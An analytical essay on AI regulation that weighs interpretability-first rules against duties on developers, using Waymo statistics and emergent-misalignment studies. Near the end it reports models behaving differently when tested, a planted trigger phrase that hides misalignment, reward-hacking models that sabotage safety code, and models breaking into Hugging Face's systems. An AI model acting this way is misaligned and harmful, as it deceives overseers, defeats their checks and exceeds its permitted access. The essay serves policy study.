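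Deep uncertainty doesn't by itself favour the properties-first view. A government worried about biological weapons could screen orders for dangerous materials without learning anything about AI models. But opacity and unpredictability are partly why the odds are unknown. Research that made models easier to understand could replace a guess with an estimate, which would be useful even if it showed that the danger was small.

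Fry draws a different lesson from deep uncertainty and recommends responsive regulation that uses several instruments. Fry also argues that risk calculations can reflect existing inequalities, because someone has to decide whose interests count. Rights advocates could accept both points without putting intrinsic properties first.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing power of models. In 2025 he said that Anthropic aimed by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared the tool he envisioned to an MRI scanner. Developers would scan a model, try to fix any problems through further training, and scan it again to check whether the training had worked.

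The scan would have to remain separate from training. If developers trained a model to produce good scan results, it might learn to pass the scan without being safe. Amodei therefore advised developers to be very hesitant about training on the results.

By then, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern in the model's calculations that corresponds to an idea people can recognise, such as music that expresses discontent. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more features. He expected interpretability to become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

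Anthropic has since put more emphasis on immediate uses of interpretability. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it planned to use interpretability in assessing how models behave, and to check its methods on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, or made to pursue goals their developers did not want. In October, Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. It had done less testing with misaligned models than it intended, and it retired the goal in its existing form while considering which goals would be most effective.

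Lindsey said in December that the interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding models. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in writing. The 2027 goal never required complete understanding, so this change does not abandon it. But the change is a reason to be wary of any law that would require companies to fully understand a model before releasing it.

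### What the policy would require

A properties-first policy would begin by funding research. Arbel and colleagues say companies have an incentive to make AI more capable but much less incentive to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. They propose government grants, and suggest that the law could require companies that develop more capable AI to also invest significant resources in alignment research.

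In 2025, Amodei wanted only light rules, which would require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He also supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, partly because a larger American lead would give researchers more time to understand models before the most powerful ones arrived.

Amodei has since called for much stronger measures. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment.

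The policy would also require evidence before release. Under the licensing system that Arbel and colleagues outline, a company might need approval before developing a new AI system or using one in a new context. Depending on the system, the company would have to justify its plans on grounds such as safety, accuracy, transparency and disaster readiness. Because the company would have to show that the system was acceptable, a regulator would not have to wait for proof of harm.

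Ordinary tests can provide some of this evidence, and developers might also have to predict a model's behaviour in new situations before outsiders test it. But models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse.

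Amodei hopes interpretability will help researchers work out what a model would do in situations they cannot test. He gives the example of a clockwork watch that is ticking normally but will break next month. A person would probably miss the fault by listening to the watch but may see the weak part by opening it.

Amodei's latest proposals would give the government power over development as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to develop a model or tries to use one internally. A federal agency or licensed outside auditor would provide oversight, and independent auditors would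 have "employee-like access" to the company. The government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal within hours. Deutscher reports that they want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Anthropic also said it would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI said it had taken a similar step.

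These proposals are only partly properties-first. Under them, a model's capability determines when it needs more scrutiny, and interpretability is one way to show that it is safe. A developer could presumably satisfy them with security measures and close monitoring even if its model remained opaque.

Finally, governments could limit what opaque or unpredictable systems are allowed to do. Arbel and colleagues consider precautionary rules or prohibition suitable for highly autonomous systems, systems that improve themselves and systems with access to many physical tools. A regulator might let an opaque model suggest maintenance dates at a waterworks but forbid it to control the chemicals. Amodei notes that mortgage lending already has such a limit, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Any such limit depends on how people use the system, so even a properties-first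 policy would have to consider exposure and vulnerability.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of these ideas. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company hoped interpretability would give it a unique advantage, especially in industries that value explanations. A law requiring explanations could therefore help Anthropic against its rivals. But his later proposals could also stop Anthropic from building or releasing its own models, so self-interest explains them less fully.

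### People are opaque too

A caseworker cannot describe every mental process that led her to suspect a claimant, and her stated reasons may not be the real ones. Institutions can be just as hard to understand. The Swedish benefits agency, for example, refused to say how many people its model had flagged. Critics can fairly ask why AI should meet a standard that people do not meet.

One reply is that people have long experience of one another. Fortune (2025) points out that human mistakes tend to follow familiar patterns, which is how psychologists have identified so many common biases. Language models work differently enough that they can fail in ways a person would be very unlikely to. A supervisor knows to watch for a tired or prejudiced caseworker, but may not know what to watch for in a model.

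Another reply is that one fault can affect many people. Amodei argues that humans vary enormously, whereas AI developers use similar training methods that could fail in the same way across the industry. Many systems may also derive from a few underlying models.

Suppose each of 1,000 caseworkers has an independent 2% chance of misreading a certain kind of payslip. About 20 of them will misread it, and colleagues may notice that their decisions differ. If the agency replaces the caseworkers with one model that has a 2% chance of the same fault, there is a 98% chance that no office has the problem and a 2% chance that every office does. The average number of faulty decisions is the same, but the bad case produces about 50 times as many as human staff usually would.

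These replies do not show that AI decisions are worse overall. Arbel and colleagues accept that human discrimination may involve hostility, and that some human bias is more hidden and harder to remove than algorithmic bias. They decline to say which is worse, but note that AI systems operate on a larger scale than individual people do.

Researchers can also study a model in ways they could never study a caseworker. They can give it the same claim thousands of times, changing one fact each time, or alter part of its internal workings and see what happens. In 2025, Fortune quoted the Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson as predicting that within a year or two researchers would know more about how models think than about how people do. It is hard to say whether he was right, because the two kinds of knowledge are so different. If he was, there would be less reason to treat AI as unusually opaque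 and more reason to fund the research.

The law also limits human opacity. Officials may have to give reasons, keep records and face appeals, and companies have to let auditors examine their accounts. The comparison with people therefore supports some duties to open AI decisions to scrutiny, but counts against requiring a complete account of every calculation.

### Opaque products that people use safely

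Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before scientists discovered the main way it works. This makes it hard to accept Amodei's claim that our ignorance about AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Patients can rely on a drug that nobody fully understands if good trials show what it does. By the same reasoning, a hospital could use an opaque system to look for tumours if the system had performed well on enough scans like those of the hospital's patients.

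Supporters of the properties-first view can reply that testing a general-purpose model is weaker evidence of what will happen in use than a medicine trial is. A medicine stays the same after its trial and doesn't behave differently because it is in one, whereas a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. People may also later retrain the model, connect it to other software or give it a job that nobody tested.

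This reply works much better for general-purpose models than for a tumour detector with one fixed job. It also suggests that unpredictability is a better target than opacity. A regulator could accept an opaque system that had proved reliable in the conditions where people would use it, and refuse an understandable one that kept failing when those conditions changed. Opacity would still matter where people had a right to be given reasons, or where tests could not cover the most important situations.

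Arbel and colleagues compare AI to nuclear power and research on deadly viruses, both of which bring large benefits under strict controls. Anthropic made a similar comparison in the May 2026 version of its roadmap. It proposed a "regulatory ladder" with requirements that increase as models become riskier, and suggested that the most advanced models may need rules more like those for nuclear energy or finance. These examples support careful licensing of dangerous technologies, but they provide little evidence about opacity, since engineers understand nuclear reactors well.

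### The lack of an agreed measure

A legal limit on opacity would be hard to enforce because there is no accepted way to measure it. Counting the features that researchers have found in a model isn't enough. Finding 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet would mean finding 3% of them if it contained a billion, but nobody knows the true total or which features matter most for safety. Amodei himself opposed a legal duty to scan models in 2025 because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

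A regulator could test whether people can find faults in a model instead of measuring opacity directly. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. An independent body could run many such exercises and record how often a developer's methods found the planted flaw and how often they produced a false alarm.

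Such a score would be useful but incomplete. Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, and a good result on one model might not carry over to a more capable one. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that interpretability may have problems as serious as those of testing a model from the outside.

Legal standards, such as reasonable care, often don't depend on exact measurements. The licensing system that Arbel and colleagues outline would likewise require sufficient justification rather than a particular opacity score. Regulators could then raise their expectations as research improved, but companies might struggle to know in advance what would satisfy regulators. Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that badly chosen tests could become "safety theater", wasting developers' time without making anyone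 safer. He thought regulation should start with transparency laws, with stronger rules to follow if stronger evidence of danger emerged. His proposals of November 2026 suggest that he now thinks stronger rules are warranted.

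## The case for combining the two through duties on developers

Amodei's latest proposals would give auditors access to a whole company as well as its models. Supporters of the combined view base their policy on duties of this kind. They think lawmakers don't have to choose between addressing harmful outputs and addressing a model's intrinsic risks, because the same companies shape both. A company that trains a model also decides how to test it, who can use it and what to do when it goes wrong, so supporters want the law to make it manage both kinds of risk.

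### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which covers large AI developers as organisations. Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. In 2024, Ball had argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, for relying on technology-neutral laws about conduct. He and Ramakrishnan note that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal, but they propose adding a separate regime for the most advanced developers.

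Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The figure is only an example, and legislators could choose another sum or count only spending on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. They expect this group to change more slowly than the models it produces, which would make the law easier to keep up to date.

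Some advocates of duties on developers compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time, but they supervise a bank as a whole because its products can quickly become risky if its internal processes fail. Similarly, a widely used AI system faces new attacks after release, so its safety depends on how well the developer keeps monitoring it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the regime should be. At a minimum, companies would disclose their riskiest activities, including training, safety tests and internal uses of their models. A stricter law could require a risk management plan, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspections.

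### Why they reject rules on models and on uses

A law that applies to particular models has to define what counts as a model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their systems, so it is often unclear when they have made a new one. Under an entity-based law, which applies to the developer, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between.

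Besides the weaknesses of training compute as a proxy, Ball and Ramakrishnan see a problem with laws that apply only to models with dangerous properties. A developer could avoid such a law by not looking for those properties, which would be a bad incentive because the public depends heavily on developers to investigate them.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's algorithms, or an employee might sabotage its security. A company might own a highly capable agent that lacks information about dangerous biology and a weaker model that contains a great deal of it. Each could seem acceptable when tested alone, but together they could help someone make a weapon.

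Rules on how AI is used fail for a different reason. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can rarely detect this and may be its victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think such rules can burden far more people than intended. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. On their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm chose who saw the advert.

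The Texas example counts more against broad drafting than against rules on uses. A legislature could limit the duties to software that ranks or rejects applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on uses may be necessary. Their proposal does not deal with task-specific systems, such as a benefit agency's fraud detector.

### Making organisations manage their own risks

Management-based regulation requires an organisation to identify its own risks, write a plan to control them, carry out the plan and document the results, all under a regulator's supervision. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that this suits AI better than fixed rules do. A guardrail works on a road because engineers know where the road goes, but AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for regulators to mark out a safe path in advance.

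Their example is a ban on using race as an input. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban might stop the developer from checking for this. A duty to find and reduce discrimination would leave the developer free to use whatever method worked.

The usual procedure is a cycle called "plan-do-check-act". A benefit agency would first write down its fraud detector's purpose and how it might fail, such as by wrongly flagging one group more often than another. It would then add safeguards and test them on a random sample of claims. If it found a false-positive rate of 3% for one group and 7% for another, it would have to respond, perhaps by retraining the model or suspending it. Repeating the cycle matters because a correction that works on test data can fail in use, as Amsterdam discovered.

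A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why one duty might have to cover several kinds of failure. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark street 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but could not classify her or predict whether their paths would cross. The human monitor who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. A good plan would also have considered whether a bored monitor was a reliable safeguard.

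This kind of regulation has worked elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite research finding that toxic air pollution fell in American states that made companies plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness fell after similar rules for food producers. Regulators can measure pollution and count cases of food poisoning, so the evidence is more relevant to frequent AI harms, such as wrongful flags, than to rare disasters.

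The strictness of the duties would depend on the system and its setting, just as a large dog in a playground needs a stronger leash than a small one in the wilderness. Coglianese and Crum would first ask whether a human doing the same task would need regulation. If a type of system had leaked sensitive information before, a regulator might require more frequent monitoring or insist on approving the company's plan. Coglianese and Crum also accept fixed rules where the right response is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

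In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) proposes an "AI Safety Management System" that puts more weight on outputs. Independent assessors would continuously examine how AI behaves in real use, and tests before release would serve only as a baseline. Duties would increase with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would receive some legal protection.

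Stoica would limit regulation to conduct that is already illegal for humans. A company could therefore discover that its model was dangerously unpredictable and have no duty to act until the model did something unlawful. Coglianese and Crum would expect the company to deal with the risk earlier. Stoica co-founded and chairs Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, so a law requiring continuous evaluation could bring Arena business.

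### Dividing duties between layers

Several organisations may share responsibility for one AI product. If a hospital builds a chatbot on an outside developer's model, the developer knows how it trained the model and the hospital knows its patients. Layered schemes give each of them separate duties.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, recommends rules for frontier developers to complement rules on particular uses. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposes that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of their own uses, but not systemic risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds a layer for users. It argues that existing thresholds guide what developers do as models become more capable, but largely leave open who may obtain those capabilities.

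| Layer | Example of a duty |
|---|---|
| Model | The developer protects the model from theft and gives information about it to regulators and customers |
| Application | The hospital assesses what could go wrong when patients use the chatbot |
| User | Access to more dangerous capabilities depends on a user's tier |

The Knight Institute essay also warns that reducing the risk in each component may not reduce the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States built a $14.5 billion flood control system around New Orleans. But along with the broken levee, weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a developer can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but the training may become less effective during the very long conversations some distressed users have.

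The essay therefore recommends starting with a harm and mapping all the people, organisations and technology that contribute to it. Officials could then decide where to intervene. The map would make a layered scheme more coherent, but someone would have to be responsible for it, since neither the developer nor the hospital sees the whole system.

### Present and future AI

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch (2026) argues against regulating present and future AI as separate subjects. People who focus on present systems often worry about discrimination, while those who focus on future ones often worry about losing control of more powerful AI. Herbosch thinks that even rules designed for future systems should help with today's problems, and that documentation can help with both present and future ones.

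Records of how a developer tested hiring software, what it found and how it tried to improve the results could help a rejected applicant prove discrimination. Similar records from a frontier developer would show regulators how its models' abilities and risks were changing.

Herbosch compares this to the Pareto principle, the idea that a small share of the effort often produces most of the benefit. He thinks requirements to keep records and share information cost companies relatively little and restrict their choice of technology less than detailed rules about how AI must perform. Because this is an analogy, legislators cannot use it to estimate how much safety they would get for a given cost.

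He criticises the EU AI Act for adding a broad set of duties without first working out where existing law falls short. As a result, he argues, it burdens some fairly harmless software and still leaves gaps in the law on liability and discrimination. But he also rejects the proposed American moratorium on state AI laws, because people harmed by AI would still find it hard to prove what had happened. He favours narrow rules that fill the gaps in existing law.

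Herbosch treats today's general-purpose models as limited systems with a predictable range of outputs. This view is harder to defend now that Anthropic's researchers have reported AI systems directing cyber exploits at real people. These incidents support his case for rules that cover present and future AI together. They also suggest that record-keeping is not enough for the most capable models, because a record does not stop a model from acting.

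### Paperwork without safety

A company can write an excellent plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that organisations may "go through the motions" unless someone checks their work. The Knight Institute essay adds that even sincere companies can miss dangers, because corporate routines filter out information about risk. For example, an engineer's serious doubts about a model might reach the board as a single line in a long report.

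The usual reply is to require audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders rigorously assess leading AI companies' safety and security practices. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

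Legislators have often been reluctant to require outside evaluations. CSIS found that drafts of both the California and New York laws required them, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the final versions. Illinois kept its audit requirement, though its auditors will check only whether developers follow their own policies.

An audit of that kind cannot strengthen a weak policy. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. Their proposal is compatible with management-based regulation if officials set the required level of safety and companies choose how to reach it. But officials would then have to specify what level of safety is enough, which is one of the difficulties management-based regulation was supposed to ease.

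### Who could check the work

Regulators may not know enough about AI to judge a company's plan. Coglianese and Crum see it as an advantage that regulators would not need the same knowledge as every firm, but regulators would still need to know enough to recognise a bad safety test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework, points out that the framework relies on things that do not exist yet, including ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. According to the commentary, these will probably take years to develop.

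Governments can give the work to an agency with related experience. New York chose its Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience should help it assess whether a developer protects its models from theft, but it is less useful for judging whether a model might deceive its developer.

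Entity-based regulation also makes the shortage of experts easier to manage, because the few available could concentrate on five to ten companies. Management-based duties for every organisation that uses AI would spread them much more thinly. Governments could start with records and incident reports, which need less expertise to check, and add demanding audits as the methods improve.

### Developers below the threshold

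Any threshold will miss some developers. New York originally used computing to define the large developers with the most duties, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state switched to annual revenue above $500 million, as in California. A new company with huge investment and few customers could fall below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would be more likely to cover it.

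Companies might also try to evade a spending test. A developer that spent $1.2 billion could split the work among three subsidiaries that each spent only $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious in such a small industry.

Small developers with dangerous models are a more serious problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators have been able to focus on large companies because building bigger models takes enormous amounts of computing power and energy. If cheaper methods become good enough, that focus will miss more of the danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover any general-purpose system whose performance was no more than a year behind the best, whatever its developer spent, though it acknowledges problems with relying on a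 single cut-off.

Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that covering too many developers imposes a "compliance tax" on those whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they would still regulate the leading companies and invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. For a public agency or an employer, size matters less, because a management-based duty can depend on what the organisation uses AI to do.

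### Setting priorities

A duty to manage every risk leaves a company to choose which risk to deal with first. Suppose a developer learns that its model gives women slightly worse career advice than it gives men, and that it might help someone attack a power grid. The advice affects millions of people every day, while the attack is unlikely but could be disastrous. If the company has one safety team, its managers will decide which problem gets more attention, and they may favour the one that threatens profits.

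Coglianese and Crum would adjust the duties to the potential harm, and Stoica would also consider a system's autonomy and reach. Both methods help a regulator decide which systems need the most supervision. They are less helpful when one system poses two very different risks. Legislators could set minimum requirements for each risk, so that a company could not neglect discrimination to focus on preventing cyberattacks, or the reverse. But they would have to decide how demanding each minimum should be, and so would still face part of the original choice about which risks to put first.

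Existing frameworks show that policymakers can agree on much of the procedure without agreeing on priorities. All nine that CSIS compared include the same four steps for developers: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. But the EU's Code covers a wider range of harms than the American bills do, so a developer could follow the same steps in California and in Europe while looking for different harms.

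## Whether harms can be foreseen without understanding the system

A developer required to assess risks can assess only those it can foresee. People who want policy to put harmful outputs first tend to think that watching a system in tests and in use gives enough warning. Those who would put opacity and unpredictability first reply that past behaviour can mislead, especially when nobody knows what produced it.

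### Counting crashes

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the best case for relying on observation. Nobody can fully explain how the neural networks in these cars make each decision, but the cars have driven far enough for anyone to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. In September 2026, Waymo said its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the distance as 271 million miles and notes that the reduction was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

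These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185. A count of 185 could vary by about 27 either way by chance, which would change the 82% reduction by less than three percentage points.

Waymo ran this study itself, and it was observational, since nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo's cars or human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, described the company's method in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles. They compared the crashes Waymo had to report to the federal safety regulator with police records of human crashes in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures because people often don't report minor crashes and Waymo's cars drive more on some streets than on others. They counted every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

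The estimate for human drivers is therefore the weakest part of the comparison. If it were twice the true figure, human drivers would have had about 513 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be large, at 64% instead of 82%.

An outside study also favours Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined roughly 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. That is surprisingly close to the IIHS figure for crashes, given that most crashes injure nobody. Different cities, definitions or adjustments could explain the similarity, but it is a reason not to rely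 on the exact percentages.

Two studies agree that Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do, and neither needed to explain how the software works. However, Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) also suggests that the results were less favourable in Austin.

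### The freeway closure

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

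The 82% figure did not reveal this because it is an average over all the miles the cars drove, and very few of those miles involved a police line across a freeway. The cars could handle that situation badly every time without noticeably changing the average.

However, the closure is only weak evidence that regulators need to understand the software. Anyone listing what happens on freeways would include roadworks, and Waymo could stage a closure on a test track to see what its cars did. The authorities also noticed the behaviour by observation and acted before it hurt anyone. They could do this because the first failures happened to be harmless, and with other kinds of system they may not be.

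### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians have a simple way to work out what a clean record shows. Suppose an event has the same probability, p, of happening in each trial. The probability that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability at 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e<sup>−pn</sup>, so pn is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). This gives the rule of three:

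highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

When n trials produce no events, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n, because a higher rate would produce no events less than one time in 20.

If some type of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, its rate would probably be below one in 90 million miles. Fatal crashes are about that rare among human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. They calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence about injuries, which are fairly common,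 and much weaker evidence about deaths.

The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. A company that updates its software or expands to a new city is no longer repeating the same trial. The examples below are hypothetical except for the distance in the first row.

| Clean record | What it rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 270 million miles in all conditions | More than one event in 90 million miles |
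| 27 million miles with the latest software | More than one in 9 million miles |
| 5.4 million miles on freeways | More than one in 1.8 million miles |
| 300 freeway closures | More than one in 100 closures |

A fleet could have all four records at once. A regulator deciding whether to allow the cars on freeways would learn most from the last two rows, which contain the least data. Miles driven before an update still count for something, because most of the software may be unchanged. Deciding how much they count requires knowing what changed and whether it matters, so even a driverless car's record can't be interpreted without some understanding of the system.

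General-purpose models are harder to assess in this way. If a developer tests a chatbot in three million conversations and finds no serious failures, the rate of such failures is probably below one in a million. But if the public has 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, it could still fail seriously 100 times a day. The public's conversations may also differ from the developer's tests, and some users will search for requests that make the chatbot fail. The rule of three does not apply to these users, because they do not choose their requests at random.

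### A narrow lesson with wide effects

Researchers have also found that a small change to a model can alter its behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

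On eight questions that the researchers selected, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions before the extra training. On a larger set of questions that the researchers fixed in advance, the rate after training was about 6%.

The researchers then kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become misaligned. The misalignment therefore depended on more than the code, perhaps on whether the assistant seemed to be deceiving someone. An inspector who read only the code could not have told which set of examples would cause misalignment.

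Later experiments reproduced the effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

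These results show that people can fail to foresee a harm, but the researchers discovered this one by observation. If 6% of answers are misaligned, a tester who asks 50 general questions has about a 95% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer. A company that retrains a model to write code could guard against this problem by also testing the model on other subjects.

Another version of the experiment is more troubling for supporters of observation. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Without the phrase, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.1% of the time. When the phrase was included, it gave them more often than the model in the original experiment. A tester who did not know the phrase could ask 1,000 questions, get only good answers and conclude that the model was safe. More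 questions without the phrase would hardly help, because the phrase triggered the problem.

The experiment shows that a system can fail rarely in testing but often in circumstances the tester has not thought of. It doesn't show how often such circumstances arise by accident, because the researchers planted that phrase deliberately.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found some evidence that examining a model's internal workings can help developers foresee harms. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters in the model's training text. The pattern was stronger in misaligned models, and strengthening or weakening it made a model's answers worse or better. In some cases it grew stronger before the usual test questions produced any misaligned answers, so monitoring it might have given developers an earlier warning.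 The researchers also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to correct a misaligned model.

This is one of the better arguments for interpretability, but the researchers found the pattern by comparing models whose behaviour they had already observed, so they knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. A developer could use the pattern to watch for the same problem, but it might not reveal a new one.

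### From the test to real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. A test may cover too few situations or include questions similar to ones the model saw in training. Models may also behave differently in a test than in real use.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

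The researchers next gave the model standard safety training, using ordinary conversations. It then behaved well in conversation-like tests, but still misbehaved in some tests where it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was fixed. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, much as the security class did for Betley and colleagues.

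The researchers found this remedy by changing one part of the training at a time and observing the effect, without needing a complete account of the model's calculations. Knowing how training affects behaviour is also a kind of understanding, and it may be easier to obtain than full interpretability. A law would help auditors use this knowledge if it gave them access to a developer's training records, not just to the finished product.

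The gap between testing and real use is smaller for systems with one job. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate the most capable general-purpose models and were written for narrower systems. A safety assessment normally starts with a system's purpose, its likely users and the conditions in which it will operate. Waymo can describe these for its driverless cars far more precisely than a developer can for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues add that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

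A single purpose is not a guarantee, however, as the reversal of bias in Amsterdam's welfare model showed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while their developer was testing them. Hugging Face first announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but didn't know which model was responsible. The agent took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

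On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company later said it had never intended to release. OpenAI had been measuring the limits of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it had made them less likely to refuse and left off the safeguards it uses for the public.

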